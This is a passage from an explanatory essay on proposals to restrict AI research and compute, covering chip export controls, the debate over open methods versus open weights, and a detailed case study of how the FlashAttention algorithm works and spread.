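By the third year, an unmonitored cluster could do in a month or less what the treaty was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues accept that governments may be unable to monitor ordinary consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. The remaining option is to restrict the algorithmic methods.

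They have two worries besides steady improvement. The first is that a single advance can arrive without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the threefold rate. The second is that some approach other than today's neural networks might need far less compute from the outset, which would make the thresholds irrelevant.

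But the table probably overstates the problem. The usual estimates of progress all come from a period when developers had more compute every year and could learn from the outputs of stronger models. A cap would take away much of both. Some methods also yield larger gains when more compute is used, so a developer with 16 chips would benefit little from them. The estimate for small training runs cited earlier is only 1.5-fold progress a year. At that rate, progress would take 5.7 years to weaken the cap of 10^25 by a factor of ten.

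A cap on compute would not stop algorithmic progress. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small language models at two sizes with and without several well-known methods. The methods they had classed as independent of scale gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5, even in these small models. The scale-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and made little difference to the larger ones. A cap would therefore hold back some kinds of progress much more than others. It might also leave researchers short of chips for experiments, and Barnett's 2025 catalogue of 36 innovations offers some evidence on this question.

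Barnett also wants to act early because he thinks continued progress in methods is almost impossible to reverse. Governments could in principle track down missing chips, though it would be hard, whereas no one can make researchers forget what they have learned.

### What the draft treaty would forbid

The treaty's eighth article restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks, or that would make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds of work:

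- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its capabilities or cut the compute it needs
- methods for training across many scattered sites, or for evading the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal, and the draft treaty encourages it. An international office would sort the restricted research into work that states must monitor and work they must prohibit, and could move the boundary as the science changed. States also could not fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or otherwise help with prohibited research.

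Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them which research is restricted and punishes violations. It would also run a secure channel for people who accidentally discover something restricted. The United States and China would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones, and would track where they are employed. Auditors from the two countries would work inside certain organisations, such as former AI labs.

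The number of people involved depends on whom a government includes. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think that only some hundreds of them are critical to the most advanced models. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Monitoring the company staff and conference attendees looks feasible for a determined state, but no state could interview millions of people.

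The checks on compute would help to enforce the research ban. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only approved methods, so an inspector who found an unfamiliar technique would have evidence that someone had done forbidden research. This is one of the draft's better ideas, since it is easier to check what people's chips are running than what people are thinking. It would not cover runs too small to need approval.

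Whistleblowers would be protected from retaliation and offered asylum, and no confidentiality agreement could stop them from reporting violations. States could also request an inspection of a suspected site, with access within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory, leaving the other to rely on its intelligence services.

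### Evasion and scientific freedom

Barnett concedes that restrictions on research could fail in several ways. Researchers might move to a country that refuses to cooperate. Governments might run secret programmes inside military sites that they will not open to inspectors. Even a government with no such programme would struggle to prove it, and its rivals might abandon the agreement on suspicion alone. Barnett sees some protection in the small number of people who can advance the most capable models, because others would notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. That would help expose a large programme, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers working on an unconventional approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

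AI that can do AI research would be a more serious problem, because a ban enforced through interviews, employment records and whistleblowers depends on the researchers being people. A model doing their work would have no employer to report and might run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. Barnett wants governments to act before such models exist, and notes that AI companies are racing to build them.

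Another objection is that states should not forbid people to investigate, teach or publish ideas. The treaty proposal itself calls restricting research "normally a bad idea". Under the draft, a lecturer could commit an offence by teaching a prohibited technique, and a scientist in a neighbouring field could face questions from foreign officials. Researchers also cannot always tell in advance whether an experiment is prohibited, because its purpose is often to find out whether a new method will greatly reduce the compute that training needs.

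The transformer shows how hard it would be to keep such a ban narrow. Its inventors presented it as a system for translating English into German and French, which looks like research on a particular application. According to figures from Sanderson and colleagues, the basic version took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, about 1/3,000 of the level at which the treaty's monitoring begins. Neither the compute thresholds nor a ban limited to openly general-purpose AI would clearly have covered the most important advance of the past decade. A ban broad enough to cover the next one would have to include a good deal of ordinary machine learning.

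Scher and colleagues reply that a limit on compute alone would not hold. They note that the United States already restricts some nuclear research, and that biologists agreed in 1975 to forgo certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They answer the charge that their treaty invites authoritarian abuse by arguing that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. How persuasive their case is depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or who thinks Pilz's head start leaves enough time for defence, has little reason to accept such restrictions on science.

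### Chip controls in late 2026

Nothing like this treaty is in force, and the proposal says that the political will does not yet exist. But the United States does restrict who can buy chips. It has expanded its export controls on advanced computing in stages since October 2022, and it bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. This is close to controlling compute without limiting research, but it targets a foreign rival. American companies face no compute cap, and the aim is to keep them ahead.

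Until recently the controls had a large gap. They covered the shipment of chips but not their remote use, so a Chinese company could rent Nvidia chips in another country's data centre. The US government says that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, both bought systems with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). Even so, in July 2026 Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 because it did not have enough compute to meet demand (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*).

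By early November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips to rent in Europe. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described this as a loophole in American law. Days later, a report described a deal by Moonshot to rent 32 servers with banned Nvidia B300 chips in China. Moonshot disputes the documents behind that report, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026).

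A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the gap. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), says the rule was written to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, because of the risk that someone will divert them.

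"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That equals about 760 H100s, or nearly fifty times the cluster that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. At half their top speed, 760 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in just over two weeks. The rule is therefore much too permissive to serve as the kind of cap MIRI wants. It may still hurt a company that competes with the largest American labs, which use many times as much computing power.

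The same rule formally withdraws most of a January 2025 regulation that the government had already said it would not enforce. The withdrawn parts include a category of export control for model weights, which the government dropped while it was tightening controls on chips.

Enforcement will be difficult. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in South-East Asia, is under criminal investigation in the United States on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department's inquiry began in 2024, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), so the case has run for about two years.

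The best evidence of the rule's effect so far is a forecast. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has some reason to stress the harm, but the July shortage makes the claim plausible. DeepSeek's chief executive made the same complaint well before the rule. Sanderson and colleagues quote him as saying that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

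Other delays are harder to attribute to the rule. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) blames it for delaying new Chinese models, including Z.AI's GLM-5.5. But the article appeared a week after the rule took effect, and data centres that already served Chinese companies had 90 days to obtain a licence. The article also blames new measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, which may well have mattered more at first.

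Distillation could weaken chip controls, since it passes on some of a model's abilities to another model without the compute used to develop them. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published in the Deccan Chronicle, describes the practice as spreading in China. Blocking it requires policing who uses a model and for what, which chip controls can't do.

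## The case for open research

Advocates of open research claim both that restricting methods won't work and that it does damage. Either claim can be true without the other. If a rival finds a company's secret method a month later, the secrecy may have been futile but nearly harmless. A research ban might work as intended and still leave outsiders unable to check what the remaining developers are doing. Someone who accepts only the first claim has no particular reason to publish, while someone who accepts only the second has to weigh the damage against the danger that the restriction prevents.

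### Why a restriction might be futile

Several groups often have the same idea, or most of its ingredients. University groups under Yoshua Bengio and Christopher Manning, for example, had published work using attention before Google's transformer paper, "Attention Is All You Need", whose title relied on readers already knowing the term (Hazy Research, 2023). Christopher Ré leads Hazy Research, the Stanford group behind FlashAttention and Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. In *The Great American AI Race* (March 2025), he adds that most researchers in the area had written code for attention themselves. So Google could hardly have kept attention secret in 2017, but this doesn't show that anyone else would soon have built the transformer. Ré also has a stake in the matter, and discloses that he has been involved in several of the companies and projects he mentions.

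Methods also cross borders. In July 2026, while US officials were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* described how researchers in Boston might refine a technique from Beijing, and others in Berlin test it, within weeks. It argued that if Washington cut American developers off, the exchange "would simply continue without them". The organisation exists to promote open source, so its position is unsurprising. Its argument is strongest against a country that stops its own developers from using foreign work. If the United States stopped its labs from publishing instead, researchers elsewhere would lose the American contribution, which could be large. If all the leading AI countries obeyed a treaty restricting the exchange, it couldn't just move elsewhere.

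The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets and limited government, concludes that a company can restrict a model without preventing others from getting the same capability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself, and gave access to only a few organisations so that defenders would have a head start. According to R Street's *Model Panic*, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same software within weeks by running several older, freely available models together.

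The example is relevant to methods because the firms made up for weaker models with a better way of using them. But it is less conclusive than R Street suggests. The firms were searching software in which Mythos had already found serious flaws, so they knew there was something to find. A delay of even a few weeks might also have helped the defenders.

A government that wants to stop dangerous methods from spreading must first recognise them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that high-risk organisations submit their results to an authority before publication, but concedes that researchers lack a strong basis for predicting how changes in AI development will affect a model's capabilities. Reviewers would therefore let through some papers describing dangerous methods, or block many harmless ones to be safe.

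### Whom a delay affects

A leaky restriction can still buy time, but it may delay the wrong people. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the decision to release a model's weights. Suppose a group finds a substitute for a withheld model at a constant rate of λ per year, so that its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that it still has no substitute after t years is

$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

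Commey's baseline assumes that well-funded attackers find substitutes for a withheld capability at a rate of 0.95 per year, and defenders, who include many independent software maintainers, at 0.70. After a year of withholding, an attacker has a 61% chance of having found a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. Immediate release would have given both the capability, raising the attacker's chance of having it by 39 percentage points and the defender's by 50. These rates are assumptions, but they show how withholding could hold defenders back more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

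The same formula also gives a reason to withhold. Casual criminals with no other route to the capability have a λ close to zero, so release raises their chance of getting it from almost zero to near certainty. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to release with few restrictions, and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

The risk of misuse by casual criminals is the strongest argument against releasing model weights, but it matters much less for publishing methods. A casual criminal gains little from a better way to pre-train language models, since pre-training one costs far too much. Post-training methods are an exception because they are so cheap to apply.

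### What a restriction might damage

Closed labs use open research too. Ré says that companies including Google use his lab's architectures but keep quiet about it, partly because they see the architectures as a competitive advantage. *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by the leaders of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes earlier open research. In the 1980s, researchers openly shared back-propagation, the algorithm by which neural networks learn from their errors. Geoffrey Hinton's university lab in Toronto then pioneered deep learning for speech and images, and others contributed public datasets and code.

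Companies used to add to this stock of published research. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* (2024) reports that they recruited academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing, but that the top firms began asking staff to keep their results secret after ChatGPT appeared. If labs keep using published research but stop adding to it, everyone, including the labs, will have less to build on.

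This argument won't persuade people who want AI to advance more slowly. If open publication speeds up progress, restricting it should slow progress, which is MIRI's goal. In a passage from *Science* that Roughly Daily reproduces, the computer scientist Emma Pierson worries that AI research may speed up the arrival of dangerous models whether or not researchers publish it.

The loss of outside scrutiny is a greater concern. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), co-director James Landay argues that researchers without the training data and code can only guess from the finished system how the data shape a model's cultural assumptions, and can't test new designs at the scale where new behaviour appears. Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) describes safety as "error correction" and compares AI with medicine and aviation, which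 became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

Labs also keep some safety research to themselves. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites current and former employees who say so, and notes that outside researchers then have to guess what the labs are doing. The evidence is anecdotal, and some of the reasons may be innocent, such as lack of time to write up results. One commenter on the post points out that work on supervising very capable models also helps improve their capabilities. Labs therefore find it harder to follow Bostrom's recommendation to publish safety research when the same paper would help competitors build stronger models.

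Heath (2026) reports in *The fight to keep AI research in the open* that Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, is spending $100 million of his own money to keep AI research open. His main worry is that a few companies will decide who may work on the most advanced AI. He cites a 2026 Anthropic policy that could silently worsen the answers given to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

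Governments can cut off access as well. In June 2026 a US Commerce Department order took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute. People who relied on them had no copies of their own to use instead.

Newcomers may also pay more. The Open Source Initiative expects restrictions on open models to push start-ups towards a handful of closed services whose owners set the price. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Raffi Krikorian, 2026) cites a Mozilla report which found that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the money. This is consistent with the claim that open models save users a lot of money, but it doesn't show how far prices would rise without them. Krikorian is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and has an AI offshoot.

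### Open methods are not open weights

The argument about prices, like much of the recent case for openness, is about model weights. Advocates often begin with the history of published methods and end by defending downloadable models. The Open Source Initiative, for example, starts with the transformer paper and ends with downloadable Chinese models.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, similarly extends the case for open-source software to open weights. More than 200 organisations signed it, including OpenAI and Google, which keep many of the methods behind their leading models secret. Supporting open weights didn't commit them to publishing those methods.

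Yoav Artzi (2026) argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest dominates every side of this debate. Nvidia, another signatory, benefits if many companies train models and none is strong enough to develop its own chips. Open models could lower the very high valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Academics need open models for their research, and Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, includes himself. These interests help explain why so many people defend the kind of openness that suits them, but they don't make anyone's argument wrong.

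*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) proposes judging the openness of each part of an AI system separately. It lists eight parts: compute, data, source code, model weights, system prompts (standing instructions from the developer to the model), operational controls and records, applications, and the people who do the work. Each can be more or less open, and different companies often control different parts. Publishing the source code of traditional software achieved most of what openness could offer. With AI, someone may have the code and still lack the data to train a model or the chips to run it.

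Nobel and colleagues don't regard openness as good in itself. Publishing a model's safety tests, for example, lets outsiders check them but also shows attackers what to evade. They criticise the US government for blurring the differences between kinds of openness. A 2024 Commerce Department report dealt almost entirely with the risks of releasing weights, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan treated "open source" as if it meant "open weight".

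Methods are not listed separately among the eight parts. Researchers carry many methods in their heads, so employment law affects how methods spread, even if it never mentions AI. Nobel and colleagues note that noncompete agreements keep expertise inside dominant firms, and that many people credit Silicon Valley's growth partly to California's refusal to enforce them.

Publishing a method and publishing weights have quite different effects:

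| | Published method | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Developers with the chips, data and skill to apply it | Anyone with hardware that can run the model |
| Whether others can find it independently | Often | They can build a similar model, but not the same weights |
| What outsiders can check | Whether the technique works as described | How one finished model behaves |
| What a rival gains | Better models in future | A usable model now |
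| Whether the publisher can take it back | No | No |

The futility argument is stronger for methods than for weights, because a rival can discover a method independently. The argument about start-ups' costs applies more strongly to weights, since a start-up that can't afford to train a large model has little use for most improvements in pre-training.

### Will future advances come from the open?

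Landay says that nearly every major leap in AI architecture came from published research, including the transformer and mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Some of that research came from companies rather than universities or volunteer groups. Google, for example, developed the transformer. The field has benefited when companies published their work, but the leading companies now publish much less.

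The record is also biased, because outsiders can list only the advances they know about. If OpenAI found something as important as the transformer and kept it secret, Landay's list would not include it. A history of published methods therefore can't show how many good ones labs have withheld.

Advocates of academic research acknowledge its weak position. Universities lack the compute, data and software engineers to train people properly in large-model development, according to the Stanford HAI piece. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, told Turing Post that academia was "in a lull of influence", although he expects open models to drive the next ten years of AI research.

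There are some reasons to share his optimism. David Siegel argues in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* (2026) that AI's methods are far from settled and its deepest breakthroughs are still to come, so closing the field now would do the most harm. Konwinski thinks having less money could push researchers towards designs that the big labs overlook. Ré bets there are many faster and cheaper routes to AGI. But these arguments all depend on whether researchers can discover and test new methods without a frontier lab's compute.

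### What openness gives to rivals, criminals and large firms

The most serious objection is that anything researchers publish is permanently available to everyone. Nobel and colleagues point out that DeepSeek built on open Western architectures, and that criminals used the open model GPT-J to make WormGPT, which writes malware and convincing phishing emails. Even R Street Institute reports that hackers on Russian-language platforms discussed how to remove the safety controls from GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A developer can publish a secret method later but can do very little about a danger discovered after publication, which is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a method is.

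Openness may also help defenders. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) accepts that broad access could speed up work on countermeasures, but argues that attackers may still have the advantage in areas such as biology. It proposes controlling access to sensitive AI research systems mainly through the large amounts of compute they need, rather than through secrecy about algorithms, which people can copy too easily.

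Openly published methods may also strengthen the companies whose power Konwinski fears. Pilz and colleagues argued that when everyone learns the same method, the lab with the most compute keeps its lead. According to Nobel and colleagues, large firms can give away model weights and still keep their power through chips, cloud services, private data and skilled staff. Meta's release of its Llama models put pressure on rivals that charged for access and encouraged outsiders to build tools around Meta's design. Ré's complaint that closed companies quietly use his lab's work is further evidence that openness can benefit firms that give little back.

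Advocates have answers to these objections. On misuse, the signatories of the Microsoft letter accept that developers lose control of weights after release, but argue that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. Krikorian adds that a closed lab can cut off only its own customers, and that the attackers people fear most were never its customers. About two million open models are already available on the hosting site Hugging Face, and many run on a laptop. That is a good reply to the worry about determined attackers, but a weaker one to the worry about casual attackers. Artzi compares a model's safeguards to a locked gun cabinet, whose lock may fail but which is still safer than leaving the gun out.

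On foreign rivals, the R Street Institute replies that developers in Jakarta or Nairobi won't wait for Washington to settle its access rules and will use Chinese models if American ones are unreliable. Ré also wants the world's AI to run on American technology. This is a reason for the United States to compete through open models, but it doesn't make a dangerous method safer to publish.

Konwinski, who supports openness but not unconditionally, has the most direct answer on concentrated power. He proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, in which scientists from many institutions would share compute, advanced models and engineering support. Outsiders could then use new methods as well as read about them. Artzi asks who would pay. Open-source software relies mostly on people's time, while training models also takes a lot of hardware and electricity. And if some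 open models learn from the outputs of closed ones, closed labs are already funding part of their development. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the budgets of the largest private labs.

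## FlashAttention: a university method that became an industry standard

Five researchers from Stanford University and the University at Buffalo published FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, in May 2022. A year later most of the well-known open models used it. The researchers worked without a frontier lab's compute, and Konwinski and Ré hope small groups will keep making discoveries this way. FlashAttention is also simple enough to explain in full, so we can examine in some detail whether anyone could have kept it secret.

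### Why ordinary attention is slow

For every token, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. Attention multiplies a token's query by the key of each token in the text, which gives a score for each pair. A function called softmax turns the token's scores into positive weights that add up to one. The token's output is the average of all the values, using those weights. For a text of N tokens, with d numbers in each list, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, write this as

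$$S = QK^{\top}, \qquad P = \text{softmax}(S), \qquad O = PV$$

The queries Q, keys K, values V and outputs O are each tables with N rows and d columns. The scores S and weights P each have N rows and N columns, and the size of these tables causes the problem.

Nvidia's A100, the chip used in the 2022 experiments, has 40 to 80 GB of main memory, which transfers 1.5 to 2 TB a second. Its on-chip memory, beside the arithmetic units, transfers about 19 TB a second but holds only 192 KB for each of the chip's 108 processors, or about 21 MB in total. Standard attention computes S and writes it to main memory, reads it back to apply softmax, writes the result, P, to main memory, and reads P back to multiply it by V.

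For a text of 8,192 tokens, the score table has about 67 million entries. At two bytes each (16-bit numbers), it takes up 134 MB, far more than the on-chip memory can hold. That is for one head, and each transformer layer runs many heads, or separate attention computations, in parallel. Writing and reading both tables for one head moves 537 MB, which takes about 0.36 milliseconds at 1.5 TB a second. With d = 128, the matrix multiplications need about 34 billion operations, which the A100 could finish in 0.11 milliseconds at its top speed of 312 trillion a second. Moving the tables therefore takes about three times as long as the multiplications. Doubling the length of the text makes the tables four times as large.

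Researchers had known for years that attention was slow on long texts, but most tried to speed it up by approximating it, for example by ignoring some pairs of tokens. Tri Dao, FlashAttention's lead author, had worked on such methods. In an interview for Latent Space's *FlashAttention 2* (2023), he recalled learning that people who trained large models tended not to use them. The approximations did less arithmetic but often took just as long, because the time was spent moving data to and from memory.

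### How the algorithm works

FlashAttention never writes the large tables to main memory. It cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit on the chip, a technique called tiling, and deals with one block of scores at a time. In the slightly simpler order that version 2 uses, the steps are:

1. Load a block of queries into on-chip memory.
2. Load a block of keys and values, and compute the scores between them and the queries.
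3. Use the scores to update three running quantities for each query, then discard the scores.
4. Repeat with the next block of keys and values until none remain.
5. Finish the output for these queries and write it to main memory.

The difficulty is softmax, because each weight depends on every score in its row. The weight of score s<sub>j</sub> is

$$\frac{e^{s_j - m}}{\sum_k e^{s_k - m}}$$

where m is the largest score in the row. Subtracting m doesn't change the result, but it keeps the exponentials from growing too large for the computer's number format. A program that has seen only the first block knows neither the true maximum nor the full sum.

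The solution is to keep a provisional maximum m, a provisional sum ℓ and a provisional weighted total of the values, o, and to correct them as new scores come in. If a new block raises the maximum from m to m′, the updates are

$$\ell' = e^{m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'}\,o + \sum_j e^{s_j-m'}\,v_j$$

where the sums run over the new block only. After the last block, the output is o divided by ℓ.

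Suppose one query has scores of 1 and 3 in the first block and 2 and 5 in the second, and the matching values are 10, 20, 30 and 40.

| | Running maximum | Running sum | Running total of weighted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| After scores 1, 3 | 3 | 0.135 + 1 = 1.135 | 0.135 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 21.35 |
| After scores 2, 5 | 5 | 0.135 × 1.135 + 0.050 + 1 = 1.203 | 0.135 × 21.35 + 0.050 × 30 + 1 × 40 = 44.38 |

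The output is 44.38 / 1.203, or about 36.9. Ordinary softmax processes all four scores at once and subtracts 5 from each. The exponentials are 0.018, 0.135, 0.050 and 1, which add up to 1.203, and the weighted values add up to 44.38. The results agree because multiplying the old figures by e<sup>3−5</sup>, about 0.135, converts every exponential computed with the old maximum into its value under the new maximum.

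Training also has a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model's weights and needs the attention tables again. Standard attention keeps the table P in main memory for this. FlashAttention keeps only the outputs and each row's final maximum and sum, then recomputes the scores block by block. This takes more arithmetic but less time. For a medium-sized GPT-2 model with 1,024 tokens of context, Dao and colleagues counted 75.2 billion operations with FlashAttention and 66.6 billion with standard attention, but FlashAttention cut memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

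The saving in traffic follows from how often the chip has to read the same data. Let M be the number of values that fit in on-chip memory. In the original version, each block of keys and values takes up a fixed share of that memory, so the number of blocks grows in proportion to Nd/M. For each block, the chip goes through all Nd numbers in the queries. Total traffic therefore grows as

$$\frac{N^2 d^2}{M} \quad \text{instead of} \quad Nd + N^2$$

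With d = 64 and about 100 KB of on-chip memory, enough for about 50,000 16-bit numbers, d²/M is about 1/12. With d = 128 it is about 1/3, so the advantage is smaller. Dao and colleagues also proved that no exact method can beat this rate of growth for every memory size between d and Nd. At the top of that range, the inputs just fit on the chip and the formula gives Nd, the traffic needed to read them.

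Even with FlashAttention, attention remains computationally demanding for very long texts. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out that memory traffic and arithmetic both still grow with the square of the text's length, N. Only the amount of memory it occupies now grows in proportion to N.

FlashAttention uses the same formula as ordinary attention, and its output is exact in that sense. Because computers round their results, though, doing the operations in a different order can change the last digits. This is usually harmless, but *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) analyses cases in which training with FlashAttention breaks down when the numbers have too few digits.

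### What the 2022 experiments found

Dao and colleagues trained several models on a machine with eight A100s. With FlashAttention, BERT-large, an older language model from Google, reached a target accuracy in 17.4 minutes on average over ten runs. Nvidia's code, which held the speed record on a standard industry test, took 20.0 minutes.

Training the small version of GPT-2 took 2.7 days with FlashAttention, 4.7 with Nvidia's Megatron-LM code and 9.5 with the widely used code from Hugging Face. Training the medium version took 6.9, 11.5 and 21.0 days respectively. The threefold speed-up on GPT-2 given in the paper's abstract is relative to the Hugging Face code. The speed-up over Megatron-LM, which Nvidia had already optimised, was about 1.7-fold. The trained models predicted text equally well, as they should if the method is exact.

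Longer contexts improved results further. The small GPT-2 model with 4,096 tokens of context trained in 3.6 days, still faster than Megatron-LM with 1,024, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell from 18.2 to 17.5. The score for classifying hospital records rose from 52.8 with 512 tokens to 57.1 with 16,384. For legal cases from the European Court of Human Rights, it rose from 72.2 to 80.7 at 8,192 tokens, then fell to 79.2 at 16,384.

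The paper also reports the first transformer to beat chance on Path-X, a test in which a model reads a picture one pixel at a time and decides whether a line connects two points. The transformer got 61.4% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Earlier transformers had run out of memory or done no better than guessing.

### From Stanford to Nvidia's own library

The mathematics has barely changed since 2022, but the code has needed a major revision for each new generation of chips.

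| Version | Chip | Share of the chip's top speed | Speed-up | Authors' affiliations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | 25–40% | 2–4× over standard attention | Stanford, Buffalo |
| 2 (2023) | A100 | 50–73% | About 2× over version 1 | Princeton, Stanford |
| 3 (2024) | H100 | Up to 75% | 1.5–2× over version 2 | Colfax Research, Meta, Nvidia, Georgia Tech, Princeton, Together AI |
| 4 (2026) | B200 | Up to 71% | Up to 1.3× over Nvidia's library | Princeton, Meta, Colfax Research, Nvidia, Georgia Tech, Together AI |

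*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) reduces arithmetic other than matrix multiplication, because the A100 multiplies matrices 16 times faster than it does other arithmetic. For example, the new version divides by the running sum once at the end instead of after every block. It also spreads a single long text over many of the chip's processors, which would otherwise be idle. Dao credits Phil Tillet, who had already suggested this second change and built it in Triton, OpenAI's language for programming such chips. So within about a year of publishing the original FlashAttention, the Stanford group was getting useful ideas from people who had read its work.

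*FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) reports that version 2 reached only 35% of the H100's top speed. The H100 can multiply matrices while its other units do other work, so version 3 computes the softmax for one block while multiplying matrices for another. Version 3 can also use 8-bit numbers, which raised its speed from 740 trillion to nearly 1,200 trillion operations a second.

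The B200 multiplies matrices more than twice as fast as the H100 but computes exponentials no faster, so softmax became a bottleneck. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) computes some of the exponentials on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, with a close polynomial approximation. It also skips the rescaling step when the running maximum has risen only a little, and the final division corrects for this.

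Researchers were still using version 4 as the benchmark in late 2026. A September draft by Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, improved on it by an average of 7.3% over 24 test cases. *AVO* (2026) uses AI agents to search for faster attention code for the same generation of chips, and treats version 4 as already highly optimised.

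FlashAttention spread quickly. By July 2023 the open models LLaMA, Falcon, MPT and RedPajama all used it, according to Latent Space, and an engineer had built it into PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use. According to the developers' web post on *FlashAttention-4*, they released their code eight months before describing it in full, and worked with Nvidia's engineers to add parts of it to cuDNN, Nvidia's own library. The latest cuDNN is about as fast as FlashAttention-4.

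The method also works on chips that Nvidia doesn't make. *HiFA4* (2026) adapts it to Ascend, the AI chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. A country that cannot buy the best American chips can still use a published American method to get more performance from its own chips.

### Would someone else have found it?

Nearly all the parts of FlashAttention were public before 2022. Tiling is a standard computing technique. Dao traces the idea of designing programs around fast and slow memory to the 1980s, when banks had to sort more transactions overnight than fitted in a computer's fast memory. Maxim Milakov and Natalia Gimelshein of Nvidia published the running softmax in 2018. In late 2021, Markus Rabe and Charles Staats of Google used it to compute attention in blocks without storing the full table.

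Rabe and Staats came very close to FlashAttention. Their method saved most of the memory but ran no faster than standard attention, and sometimes slightly slower, because they designed it to reduce how much memory attention uses, not how much data moves to and from it. They also kept a separate partial output for each block and combined them at the end, whereas FlashAttention updates a single output as it goes. The Stanford and Buffalo group discussed the algorithm with Rabe and Staats, and built its code on a fast attention program that Nvidia had published, with help from the engineer who wrote it. So the university method depended heavily on companies that were willing to share their work.

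Dao called combining these ideas "kind of a natural idea", so someone else would probably have done it before long, most plausibly at Nvidia or Google. But nobody had published the combination, even though the running softmax had been public for four years and many people wanted faster attention. People who knew how chips worked had struggled to split softmax into blocks, and most of those who knew the softmax trick weren't thinking about memory traffic. Without FlashAttention, a delay of one or two years seems a reasonable guess, though there is little to base it on. A closed lab may also have had something similar before May 2022 and said nothing.

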